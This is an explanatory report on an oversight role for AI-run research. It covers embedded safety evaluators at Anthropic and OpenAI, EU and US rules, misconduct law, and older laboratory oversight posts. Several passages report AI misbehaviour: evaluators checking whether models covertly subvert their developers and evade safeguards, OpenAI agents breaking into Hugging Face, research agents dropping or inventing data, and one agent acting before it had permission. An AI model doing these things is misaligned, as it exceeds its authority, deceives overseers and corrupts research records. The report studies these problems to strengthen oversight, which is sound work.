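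Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (15 October). They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator.

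OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows what each evaluator examines at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Employee-like access; can publish without approval, subject to redactions | Six staff in place by mid-October |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish | Review under way in October |
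| Faculty, at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | Anthropic pays for the work | Early stage in October |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions | Agreement signed |
| METR, at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access narrower than METR had proposed | Agreement signed |
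| Transluce, at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers | Agreement signed |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | Agreement signed |

Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* is the source for the subjects of OpenAI's assessments. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, the start date of Apollo's four months was still unknown on the day of the signing.

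Apollo's agreement is the most useful model for a job description among these, because it defines the task before the work begins. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Its reports will also list the questions it could not assess. The terms appear in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Someone overseeing a laboratory's agents could assess similar claims, such as that the agent used all the supplied data and that the paper reports every relevant run.

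Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026). This could discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She added that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

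OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The terms still fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an assessment can't be truly independent when the company has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. That is a fair objection to the scope of the work, but the right to publish unfavourable findings still gives the evaluators some independence.

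Evaluators' financial ties to the laboratories are another source of doubt. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

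Evaluators can do useful work with less access than this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, broad questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An overseer of AI-run research would do similar work, checking whether the evidence supports a claim.

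METR published two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting in October and November. It is hard to tell how much the new access contributed. The 11-week examination of Anthropic's research that METR published on 5 November must have begun by about late August, before either company made its pledge.

The evaluators also face the problem of scale that affects everyone who supervises agents. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even a skilled investigator with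 good access may therefore not meet King's condition about time.

These evaluators differ from the overseer defined at the start. They mainly examine whether models are dangerous and whether safeguards work, and only occasionally whether a research result is correct. Their main power is to publish rather than to stop a run. No law required the companies to give them access. OpenAI connects its programme with the White House accord that several AI companies signed in September, but that accord is also voluntary.

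### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to appoint overseers. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, and the Act divides the work between the company that makes a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to:

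- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. King's list also includes competence and authority. The provider must supply much of the information through the system's instructions and design. Neither article explicitly mentions time, but giving an overseer only two minutes for each decision would hardly count as support.

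The Act does not create a profession. It prescribes no job title, qualification or maximum number of systems per person, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. It sets a minimum number of people only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. A research institution could adopt the same rule for especially important results, but the Act doesn't require it to.

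These duties mostly don't apply to scientific research, partly because of two exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, along with their output. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems before they go on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

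The other reason, which applies even to systems without an exemption, is that ordinary scientific analysis is not on the Act's list of high-risk purposes. The list includes uses in education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act also classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates.

| Situation | Do Articles 14 and 26(2) apply? |
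|---|---|
| An institute builds an agent solely for scientific research | No, because of Article 2(6) |
| A laboratory uses a commercial general-purpose agent to analyse corrosion data | No. Article 2(6) doesn't cover a general product, but the use is not high-risk |
| A company tests an unreleased AI system in its own laboratory | No, because of Article 2(8) |
| A company tests an unreleased high-risk system in real-world conditions | Article 2(8) gives no exemption, so the answer depends on the Act's separate rules for such tests and on other laws |
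| A university uses AI to decide whom to admit | Yes, once the duties take effect |

Much AI-run research falls in the second row. The Act applies to these systems except for its high-risk duties, though a university's lawyers might mistakenly assume that the research exemption protects the work. If the same laboratory used the agent to rank job applicants, it would need a trained overseer for the hiring decision, but still not for the corrosion study.

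The duties have not started. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For now, the two articles are more useful to research institutions as a model for their own rules than as law.

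### China and the research funders

China regulates research ethics more directly. Its trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, in force since December 2023, make institutions responsible for managing research ethics. Those that work in ethically sensitive areas of the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a review committee with at least seven members, including people from outside the institution. The head of a project applies to the committee, which considers the risks and whether the staff are qualified. The committee reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year.

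Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including those developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that pose risks to safety or health. This could cover some systems that control laboratories. But the second review is required because of the risk from the system being developed, and the Measures do not assign anyone to check the findings of an AI research agent. An AI-run study on animals would need a review because it uses animals, whether a person or an agent chose the experiments.

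Research funders have concentrated on how people write and review applications. In December 2023, the US National Science Foundation made applicants responsible for the accuracy and authenticity of anything they submit, including text from generative AI, and encouraged them to disclose whether they had used it. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has not considered applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicants' original ideas. It also limits each principal investigator to six applications a year.

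The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research cover more of the research process. They hold researchers accountable for the integrity of content they produce with AI, and advise institutions to monitor how their staff use it. All three funders' documents leave responsibility with the researcher or principal investigator, and none requires a separate overseer.

Many funders already require a data management plan, which describes how a project will store and share its data. Without creating a new post, they could also require a responsibility map from any project that plans to use research agents, with an estimate of how many hours the person verifying the conclusions will have for that work.

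## How would the job differ from the principal investigator's and the research integrity officer's?

Since funders leave responsibility with the principal investigator (PI), an overseer would join a project where someone already answers for the results. An institution needs to know what the rules require of the PI and the research integrity officer before it can decide what an overseer should do. US rules leave a good deal for an overseer, because they give the PI broad duties without specifying how much checking is involved, and the research integrity officer's detailed duties begin only when there is an allegation.

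### What a principal investigator answers for

A US federal research grant normally goes to the institution, which names the principal investigator (PI). Under 42 CFR Part 52, the regulation for National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grants, the PI is the person the institution judges fit to direct the project and is responsible for its scientific and technical direction. NIH's grants policy makes the PI accountable to the institution for the proper conduct of the project and for the required reports.

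Under the government-wide grant rules, 2 CFR Part 200, an institution generally needs the funder's approval if the PI leaves the project for more than three months or cuts the time they spend on it by 25%. The rules set no minimum time for examining data, so a PI could probably comply without ever opening an agent's log.

Canada's three federal research agencies require every researcher they fund, including the grant holder, to be rigorous in recording, analysing and interpreting data, and to keep complete and accurate records (*Tri-Agency Framework: Responsible Conduct of Research*, 2021). Laboratories hand these tasks to AI agents, so the duty covers AI-run research. But the framework doesn't specify who should check the work when an agent has done it.

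### What counts as misconduct

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulates misconduct in biomedical and behavioural research supported by its Public Health Service, which includes NIH. HHS issued the current rule, 42 CFR Part 93, in *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). Institutions must apply it to allegations received on or after 1 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*).

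Research misconduct means one of three things:

- **Fabrication:** making up data or results and recording or reporting them.
- **Falsification:** manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data or results, so that the record misrepresents the research.
- **Plagiarism:** using another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit.

A misconduct finding also requires a significant departure from accepted practices, and evidence that misconduct more likely than not occurred. The person must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Under HHS's definitions, a person acts intentionally if they aim to carry out the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they propose, perform, review or report research with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

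Honest error and differences of opinion are not misconduct. HHS had proposed to define honest error as "a mistake made in good faith", according to the National Law Review, but it dropped the definition from the final rule.

Suppose the coating in the corrosion example is for hip implants and NIH pays for the study, so Part 93 applies. The agent left out five plates, so the report misrepresents the experiment, which looks like falsification. But an investigation that finds misconduct must name the individuals who committed it, and the agent is not an individual. Neither the student nor the PI knew the plates had been left out, so neither acted intentionally or knowingly. Unless one of them was reckless, the law would probably treat the false result as an honest error.

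Many of the failures described earlier are even further from the definition. An agent that picks easy benchmarks or gives up on a good idea after five hours has done poor research without inventing or hiding anything. A-Lab's critics disputed how its makers interpreted real measurements. An overseer would spend much of their time on problems like these, and the RIO would have no reason to look at most of them.

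### When a failure to check becomes reckless

Recklessness requires both knowing about a risk and being indifferent to it. The table applies these two parts to the PI in the corrosion example. Its entries are interpretations of the definition, not rulings, and a finding would still require the other conditions to be met.

| What the PI knew and did | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Had no reason to expect the agent to drop data, and made reasonable checks | Honest error |
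| Knew that agents sometimes invent or drop data, and published without opening the log | Careless, and possibly reckless |
| Had seen this agent drop outlying readings before, and published without looking | Probably reckless |
| Saw that five plates were missing and left them out of the paper without saying so | Knowing |

The second row is the difficult case, and probably the most common. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output is reckless. They concede that charging a scientist with misconduct over an agent's actions would be unprecedented, and they ask for guidance on the difference between reckless and negligent use.

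Institutions have asked for similar guidance about supervising people. When HHS consulted on the rule, several commenters wanted examples to help them distinguish careless from reckless supervision. HHS then narrowed the definition of recklessness to require a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, but included no examples in it. The narrower wording makes the position of Resnik and colleagues harder to defend as a general rule, because a PI may know that agents make mistakes without knowing of a risk that a particular agent will invent data. The PI's defence gets weaker as more researchers document agents that invent data.

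A finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from accepted practice. If hardly anyone in a field reads agents' logs, a PI who doesn't read them hasn't departed from accepted practice. Once most institutions have someone checking the logs, skipping the check would look much more like a significant departure.

An overseer would also make the PI aware of specific risks. A PI who ignored a written warning that an agent had been deleting outliers, for example, would find it hard to claim an honest error. Some PIs might therefore prefer not to receive such warnings, so the overseer should send a copy to someone outside the project, such as the head of department.

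Overseers could also face legal risk. The definition of recklessness covers people who review research, which is usually taken to mean peer review. Whether the definition extends to internal checks is unclear, but an overseer who approved results without reading them, knowing that the agent had invented data before, would be taking a risk.

Under Canada's framework, by contrast, intent and honest error are irrelevant to whether a researcher has breached the policy. Intent matters only when the agencies decide how severe the response should be. Falsification includes leaving out data without acknowledgement in a way that makes the findings inaccurate, so the five missing plates could be a breach even if nobody knew about them. This seems harsh on a PI who had no realistic chance of finding the deletion, but it gives Canadian institutions a stronger reason to have someone check for deleted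 data.

### What the research integrity officer does

Under HHS's rule, the RIO or another designated official first assesses whether an allegation fits the definition of misconduct, whether the rule covers the research, and whether the allegation is credible and specific enough to lead to evidence. If it meets all three tests, the official must promptly secure the research records and begin an inquiry.

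The inquiry is a preliminary review that should normally take no more than 90 days. A committee may conduct it, or the RIO may do so with help from subject experts. An inquiry can't find anyone guilty of misconduct. If the allegation seems to have substance, the institution then has 180 days to complete a full investigation, unless it obtains an extension. HHS requires someone other than the RIO to make the final decision.

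This process is thorough, slow and rarely used. In the 2023 reporting period, institutions conducted 124 inquiries and 121 investigations, or about one proceeding for every 26 of the 6,394 institutions that held the required assurances in March 2024. HHS estimates that its requirements take about 961 hours of institutional work per case. No institution could spend that long on each doubtful result from an agent that finishes a project every few days.

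The RIO also depends on records that someone else has kept. The rule generally covers misconduct from the six years before an allegation. HHS's examples of research records include raw data, laboratory notebooks and progress reports but not agents' logs, although the list isn't exhaustive. By the time an allegation arrives, the software company may have withdrawn the model, in which case nobody could rerun the work as it was. An overseer who saved the instructions, logs, code and model version at the time would give the RIO records to secure.

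HHS leaves institutions free to deal with conduct outside its definition of research misconduct, and they sometimes do so through special reviews. In September 2026 the president of Dartmouth College asked a five-person committee to examine how its provost had used AI in writings published since he joined in July 2025. Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) found that he had failed to meet publications' rules on AI use or disclosure in at least two instances, and that he had not been forthcoming. The provost had told the president that he relied on older author instructions for one article, and that disclosing his AI use would have been the best approach. The committee described its evidence as limited. It worked outside the college's standing complaint procedures and made no recommendation about discipline.

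That case concerned an author's use of AI tools rather than AI-run research, but it shows how much a later review depends on which accounts were used. The committee could read logs from the college's own Claude service. It asked the provost for logs from his personal AI accounts but did not obtain them. An institution that wants its overseer to see what agents have done should require staff to run them on institutional accounts.

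### The three jobs compared

The first two columns describe existing posts under US rules. The third describes a job that an institution could create, based on the failures and limits in the earlier sections.

| | Principal investigator | Research integrity officer | Overseer (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | The project itself | An allegation of misconduct | A planned run, a warning sign or a scheduled check |
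| Timing | Before, during and after the research | Usually after the event | Mostly before and during the research, with a final check before publication |
| Independence from the project | None, since the PI leads it | Must have no unresolved conflict of interest in a case | Reports to someone other than the PI and gains nothing from publication |
| Power to stop work | Can stop the project | Secures records; Part 93 gives the RIO no separate power to halt research | Can pause a run or withhold approval until someone resolves the problem |
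| Knowledge required | The scientific field | Procedure, evidence and fair treatment, with experts for the science | The field, statistics, agents' typical failures and how to read logs |
| Answers for | The conduct and results of the project | A proper response to the allegation | The checks made, and what they could not establish |

An institution should not give the overseer's work to the RIO, even though the RIO already stands apart from research projects and knows how to handle evidence. If an allegation concerned a run that the RIO had approved, the RIO would be a witness in a case they were supposed to administer. Researchers would also be less willing to report a puzzling result to the official who handles misconduct. An overseer who finds signs of deliberate falsification should preserve the records and refer the matter to the RIO instead of investigating it.

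The boundary with the PI is less clear. Scientists disagree about which experiments are worth doing, and an overseer who could veto any of them would become a second PI, but one who hadn't won the grant. One workable limit would be to let the overseer pause a run only over safety, missing records or unsupported claims, and advise on other matters. The PI could appeal against a pause to the head of department.

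### Do the scientists who use agents already have this duty?

In a review that appeared online in *Frontiers in Genetics* in September 2026, Resnik and colleagues give authors who use research agents three responsibilities: to oversee and manage the agents carefully, to disclose what the agents did, and to be accountable for the research after publication. Accountability includes answering questions, sharing data, correcting the record and responding to allegations of misconduct.

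In their review, Resnik and colleagues distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. They compare an agent with a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but can't act on moral principles, so blame may fall on the parent, who had a duty to supervise the child and didn't. Similarly, an agent can cause a false result, but only a person can be responsible for it. Resnik and colleagues therefore reject agents as authors and advise scientists to supervise agents as they would a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expecting some mistakes.

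Resnik and colleagues raise a good objection to their own view. Institutions do not usually hold principal investigators (PIs) fully responsible for misconduct by their staff, so it may seem unfair to treat them more strictly when an AI agent is at fault. They reply that the alternative is for nobody to be responsible. That is a convincing reason for someone to answer for the work, but it doesn't follow that the same person can do all the checking. A PI may have dozens of agents running overnight.

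By the earlier rule of thumb, one person can oversee only two agents if each runs for four hours and needs a three-hour check. Resnik and colleagues accept that close oversight is labour-intensive, but argue against sacrificing accountability and rigour for efficiency. They are right to put these first, but a PI with dozens of agents would have to run far fewer or get help.

The PI also has a stake in the result, because a publishable finding helps win the next grant and a careful check may overturn it. The risk of an embarrassing retraction is a reason to check anyway, but a retraction happens only if someone later finds the error. PIs have always had this conflict of interest over their students' work, but when an agent did the analysis, there may be no student to object.

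The PI should still keep checking, since they usually know the field best and are likely to notice an implausible result first. A second person could do the checks that need more time or distance from the result, as an independent quality assurance unit does in some regulated laboratories. The PI would remain responsible for the paper. Two of the review's three authors seem open to this, since they also co-wrote the essay by Hosseini and colleagues that proposed an AI guarantor.

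Making the overseer an author would weaken the arrangement. The review considers projects in which an agent did so much that no person has earned authorship. It recommends involving people from the start, but suggests that someone could sometimes earn authorship later, for instance by auditing the data or repeating an experiment. If an overseer became an author this way, they would benefit from the paper's publication just as the PI does. The paper could describe the checks without listing the overseer as an author.

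The philosopher Neil Levy agrees that AI systems can't answer for papers, but *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024) argues that scientific authorship doesn't require people to do so either. One of his options is to require only local responsibility, in which authors answer for their own intellectual contribution. If he is right about how science works, an institution can't assume that any of a paper's authors has checked an agent's work. Local responsibility would also suit an overseer, who could answer for specific checks without answering for the whole paper.

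### One laboratory campaign, step by step

A recent experiment in Toronto shows one possible way to divide the decisions. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose measurements on a real instrument, within limits that a researcher had approved.

The aim was to find the best way to join two molecules of p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into a dye. The agent proposed testing six oxidants, the chemicals that drive the reaction, at four strengths each. Chemists reviewed the design, then prepared the 24 reactions and four controls by hand in 28 small wells. The instrument separates each mixture into its components and measures their masses and how they absorb light.

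The agent drafted the campaign's limits from the researcher's requirements. These limits covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume and number of injections (each injection is one measurement of one sample), and the wells the agent could use. The researcher approved the limits and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. From then on, the agent could pick a well, submit it, interpret the result and choose the next well without asking. It could not send commands directly to the instrument, because software checked each request first.

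In the main record of the campaign, the agent made 465 calls to its tools, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests. Six were repeats or were for wells already in the queue. Two would have created the same campaign again, two conflicted with another use of the instrument, and one came when the queue was full. The remaining one was an injection the agent tried to submit before the researcher had given it permission to act. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

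About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The campaign used only 20 injections, which was within the original limit, but a more dangerous change could have skipped approval in the same way.

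The agent obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as possible failed transfers. It left one of the 26 out of one analysis because the sample was poor. It ranked potassium permanganate well ahead of the other oxidants, and a separate analysis of the same measurements also put permanganate first. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a reference sample confirmed it.

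Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the emergency stop during the campaign, and that the software checked whether each request was authorised but not whether the chemistry was dangerous. They also acknowledge that they ran each condition in only one well, with no repeat reactions.

The missing repeats make the best amount of permanganate less certain. As the amount doubled from one well to the next, the product went from 30% of the highest value to 78%, then down to 27%, then up to 100%. The separate analysis found the same dip, so the agent probably did not misread the data. The dip could be real chemistry or a pipetting error, and measuring the same well again could not show which. Permanganate's lead over the other oxidants is large enough to hold despite this doubt.

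The researcher's limits also affected how the agent searched. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns with different limits on the number of injections. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the only replay with enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at its 21st injection.

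The table illustrates how a PI and an overseer might have divided the decisions. Liu and colleagues do not describe an overseer.

| Point in the campaign | Principal investigator | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits | Chooses the reaction, the objective and the number of injections | Asks why there are no repeat reactions, confirms that someone has assessed the hazards, and tests the emergency stop on a harmless run |
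| Raising the limit to 30 | Decides whether measuring every well is worth the instrument time | Approves the change before it takes effect and records who asked for it and why |
| Running overnight | Names someone who can make scientific decisions if needed | Sets the conditions that pause the run, and confirms that somebody will get the alert |
| Handling the three doubtful wells | Decides whether to repeat the reactions | Compares the raw signals with a rule for exclusions written in advance |
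| Writing the paper | Decides what to claim and answers for it | Confirms that the paper accounts for every well and every change to the limits, and lists what nobody checked |

An overseer would have made the clearest difference when the limit was changed. A researcher who wants more data has a good reason to bypass an awkward approval step, and doing so caused no harm in this campaign. With a hazardous reaction, the second signature could matter a great deal.

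The RIO has no part in these decisions. Nothing in the paper suggests misconduct, and Liu and colleagues disclosed both the unusable wells and the change to the limit. Part 93 would probably not apply anyway, because the paper lists no funding from the US Public Health Service. It does list a Canadian federal programme among its funders, so Canada's framework is more relevant.

Suppose a similar campaign had NIH funding, and a well with a strong result for another oxidant was missing from the paper. If a colleague alleged that the PI had left it out to protect the ranking, the RIO would assess the allegation and, if it was credible and specific, secure the instrument files, the agent's log and the overseer's notes. An investigation committee would then ask what the PI knew. If the notes showed that the overseer had pointed out the omission before publication, the PI could hardly claim not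 to have noticed it. If they showed that the overseer had approved the paper without comparing it with the list of wells, the institution would also have to examine the overseer's work.

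## What do older oversight posts in science show?

In the Toronto example, an overseer would check work that someone else directs. Laboratories that test drugs on animals have divided responsibility this way since the late 1970s. Hospitals that use radioactive materials have an officer who can stop unsafe work, and many clinical trials have outside monitors who can recommend ending them early. Research software engineers, who write and maintain code for scientists, are a different precedent because they built their profession without any law requiring it.

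### One person directs, another inspects

In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, was one of the largest American companies testing products on animals. Chemical and drug companies paid for the studies and sent the results to regulators as evidence of safety. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), noticed irregularities in an IBT rat study of the painkiller naproxen. Investigators later found that IBT had invented results and replaced dead animals without recording the replacements.

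Keith Schneider's 1983 article *Faking It*, in the *Amicus Journal*, describes a room at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) that staff called the Swamp, where a faulty automatic watering system drenched the animals. So many dead animals rotted before anyone examined them that technicians had an abbreviation for "too badly decomposed". The Environmental Protection Agency, which had relied on IBT's work to approve pesticides, judged most of the IBT studies it reviewed invalid. In 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

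The FDA had also found serious problems at the drug company G. D. Searle, and it responded in December 1978 with *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies*. This regulation covers safety studies that support applications to sell products such as drugs and food additives. It excludes human trials and basic exploratory research, so most AI-run research falls outside it. The regulation was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

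Before each study begins, the laboratory's management must appoint a study director. This scientist is responsible for how the study runs and for the analysis, interpretation and reporting of its results. A quality assurance unit, entirely separate from the people who direct and carry out the study, then has to:

- inspect the study at suitable intervals and keep signed records of what it finds
- report serious problems to the director and management immediately
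- confirm that nobody departed from the protocol without authorisation
- compare the final report with the raw data
- sign a statement in the report that gives the dates of its inspections

The IBT case suggests why the director's job and the unit's are separate. With a single director, one person has to explain any difference between the protocol and what happened to the animals, and nobody can blame a confused division of labour. But the director also wants to finish the study, and the laboratory wants to keep its client, so the director may be reluctant to report, for example, that many of the rats have drowned. The unit gives management a second account from people who did not do the work.

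This independence has limits. The unit works for the same company as the director, and it can consist of one person. The rules require separation only within each study, so a scientist could apparently direct one study and inspect a colleague's. The unit has no power to stop a study. If it reports a departure from the rules, management must make sure the director hears about it and someone corrects it.

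FDA inspectors can confirm that the unit carried out its inspections, but they have no general right to read its findings. This presumably encourages the unit to write frankly. An institution that creates an overseer will similarly have to decide who can read the overseer's notes, because the overseer may write more cautiously if a research integrity officer can seize them.

The study director must have suitable education, training and experience, but the FDA doesn't specify a degree, an examination or a number of hours. Laboratories still have a strong reason to comply, because the FDA won't consider a study in support of an application if the laboratory refuses an inspection, and it can disqualify a laboratory.

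There is little direct evidence of how much fraud or error the arrangement prevents. The rules applied to all such laboratories at once, which left no obvious comparison group. Critics have also questioned what compliance proves, since a laboratory can follow an unsuitable protocol perfectly. In 2009 John Peterson Myers, Frederick vom Saal and colleagues argued in *Environmental Health Perspectives* that regulators relied too heavily on compliant studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics. They argued that some of these studies used methods too insensitive to detect its effects.

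The same strengths and weaknesses would appear in AI-run research. In the corrosion example, an inspector comparing the report with the raw data would notice the missing plates. But the inspector would probably approve a project in which the agent had picked four easy benchmarks, if the protocol allowed that choice.

### An officer who can stop the work

The post of radiation safety officer grew largely out of the Manhattan Project, which employed specialists to protect the people building the first atomic bombs. Later accidents added to the officer's duties. In the mid-1970s, a physicist at a hospital in Columbus, Ohio, miscalculated how quickly a cobalt source was weakening, and roughly 400 patients received too much radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has required hospitals to report treatment errors since 1980.

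A hospital that uses radioactive materials must appoint an officer who agrees in writing to be responsible for its radiation protection programme. NRC's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* requires the hospital to give the officer enough authority, organisational freedom, time and resources to identify problems, start or recommend corrections, stop unsafe operations, and verify that corrections happen. The officer can delegate tasks but remains responsible for the programme. Hospitals that use the materials in several higher-risk ways also need a radiation safety committee, which includes a manager who neither uses the materials nor serves as the officer.

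This rule is a better model for an overseer's contract than the human oversight articles in the EU AI Act because it mentions time. It doesn't specify how many hours are enough, but an officer with no time to inspect anything could at least point to a breach.

There are several routes into the job. The table summarises the regulation on qualifications as FindLaw published it in January 2025.

| Route | What the candidate needs |
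|---|---|
| Certificate in health physics (radiation protection) | A science or engineering degree, at least five years' professional experience (up to two of them replaceable by graduate study) and an examination |
| Certificate in medical physics | A master's degree or doctorate, two years' practical training or supervised experience, and an examination |
| Structured training | 200 hours in the classroom and laboratory, one year of full-time supervised work, and a signed statement from an experienced officer |
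| Existing authorised role | Approval as a physician, medical physicist or nuclear pharmacist who uses these materials, and experience with the safety of similar uses |

Every route also requires training in the specific uses at that hospital. The structured route's 200 hours cover radiation physics, protection, mathematics, biology and dose measurement. Its supervised year includes checking instruments, preventing contamination and handling emergencies. The experienced officer must then state that the candidate can do the job independently. Other industries have different requirements. For industrial radiography, which uses radiation to look for flaws in things such as welds, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) required 2,000 hours of hands-on experience.

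After the NRC revised its qualification requirements in 2002, only one specialty board's certificate met them, according to the NRC's *Medical Use of Byproduct Material* (2005), and that board had designed its programme around the new rule. The other boards fell short on work experience and on the signed statement from a supervisor, so the NRC had to amend the rule. An institution that requires a certificate for overseers should first check that a suitable one exists.

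The Health Physics Society's *What are the qualifications for a radiation safety officer (RSO)?* reproduces NRC guidance accepting that nobody can be an expert in every area of a large, varied programme. The officer needs enough technical knowledge to understand most of the work in general terms. This is weak support for having a generalist oversee AI-run research. Radiation is much the same hazard in a cancer clinic as in a biology laboratory, and a meter can detect it in both, but a hidden fault in a chemistry paper may have nothing in common with one in a machine-learning paper.

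The radiation safety officer also doesn't have to be independent of the people who use the radioactive materials. A physician can be both user and officer on a new licence, and *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing*, an NRC proposal from July 2026, would allow the same on existing licences. The NRC sees no safety reason for the current restriction. The equivalent in AI-run research would be letting the principal investigator act as overseer. The arrangement is easier to defend in radiation safety because a dose reading doesn't depend on the officer's opinion and because the regulator inspects the hospital.

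Because hospitals must report serious errors, the NRC can look for patterns in them. It has found that poor training before staff treated their first patient was a root cause of many reported events. In one group of cases, untrained users put the wrong liquid through a device that produces a radioactive drug, and patients received unnecessary radiation. Other errors occurred after hospitals introduced new equipment or software. The NRC's medical advisers concluded that many errors involved people who rarely performed the treatment, which fits Bainbridge's point about lack of practice.

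These reports show where training is weak, but not how many accidents the officers prevent. Having an officer has not always been enough to prevent one. In 1992, at a clinic in Indiana, Pennsylvania, a tiny radioactive source broke off inside a cancer patient. A monitor in the treatment room gave a warning, but staff assumed it was faulty and didn't check with a hand-held meter. The patient died within days, and the source was discovered only when it set off an alarm at a waste facility. The NRC's investigation in 1993 found weaknesses in the company's oversight of its clinics. Even an officer with full authority to stop a treatment could not have acted without hearing about the warning.

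The NRC's 2026 proposal would remove fixed training hours for some physicians who have completed a relevant residency, but keep the 200-hour route for officers. It would also let a temporary officer serve for 120 days a year instead of 60, because hospitals struggle to fill the post in time. The NRC planned to publish the final rule on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

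### Monitors who watch a trial while it runs

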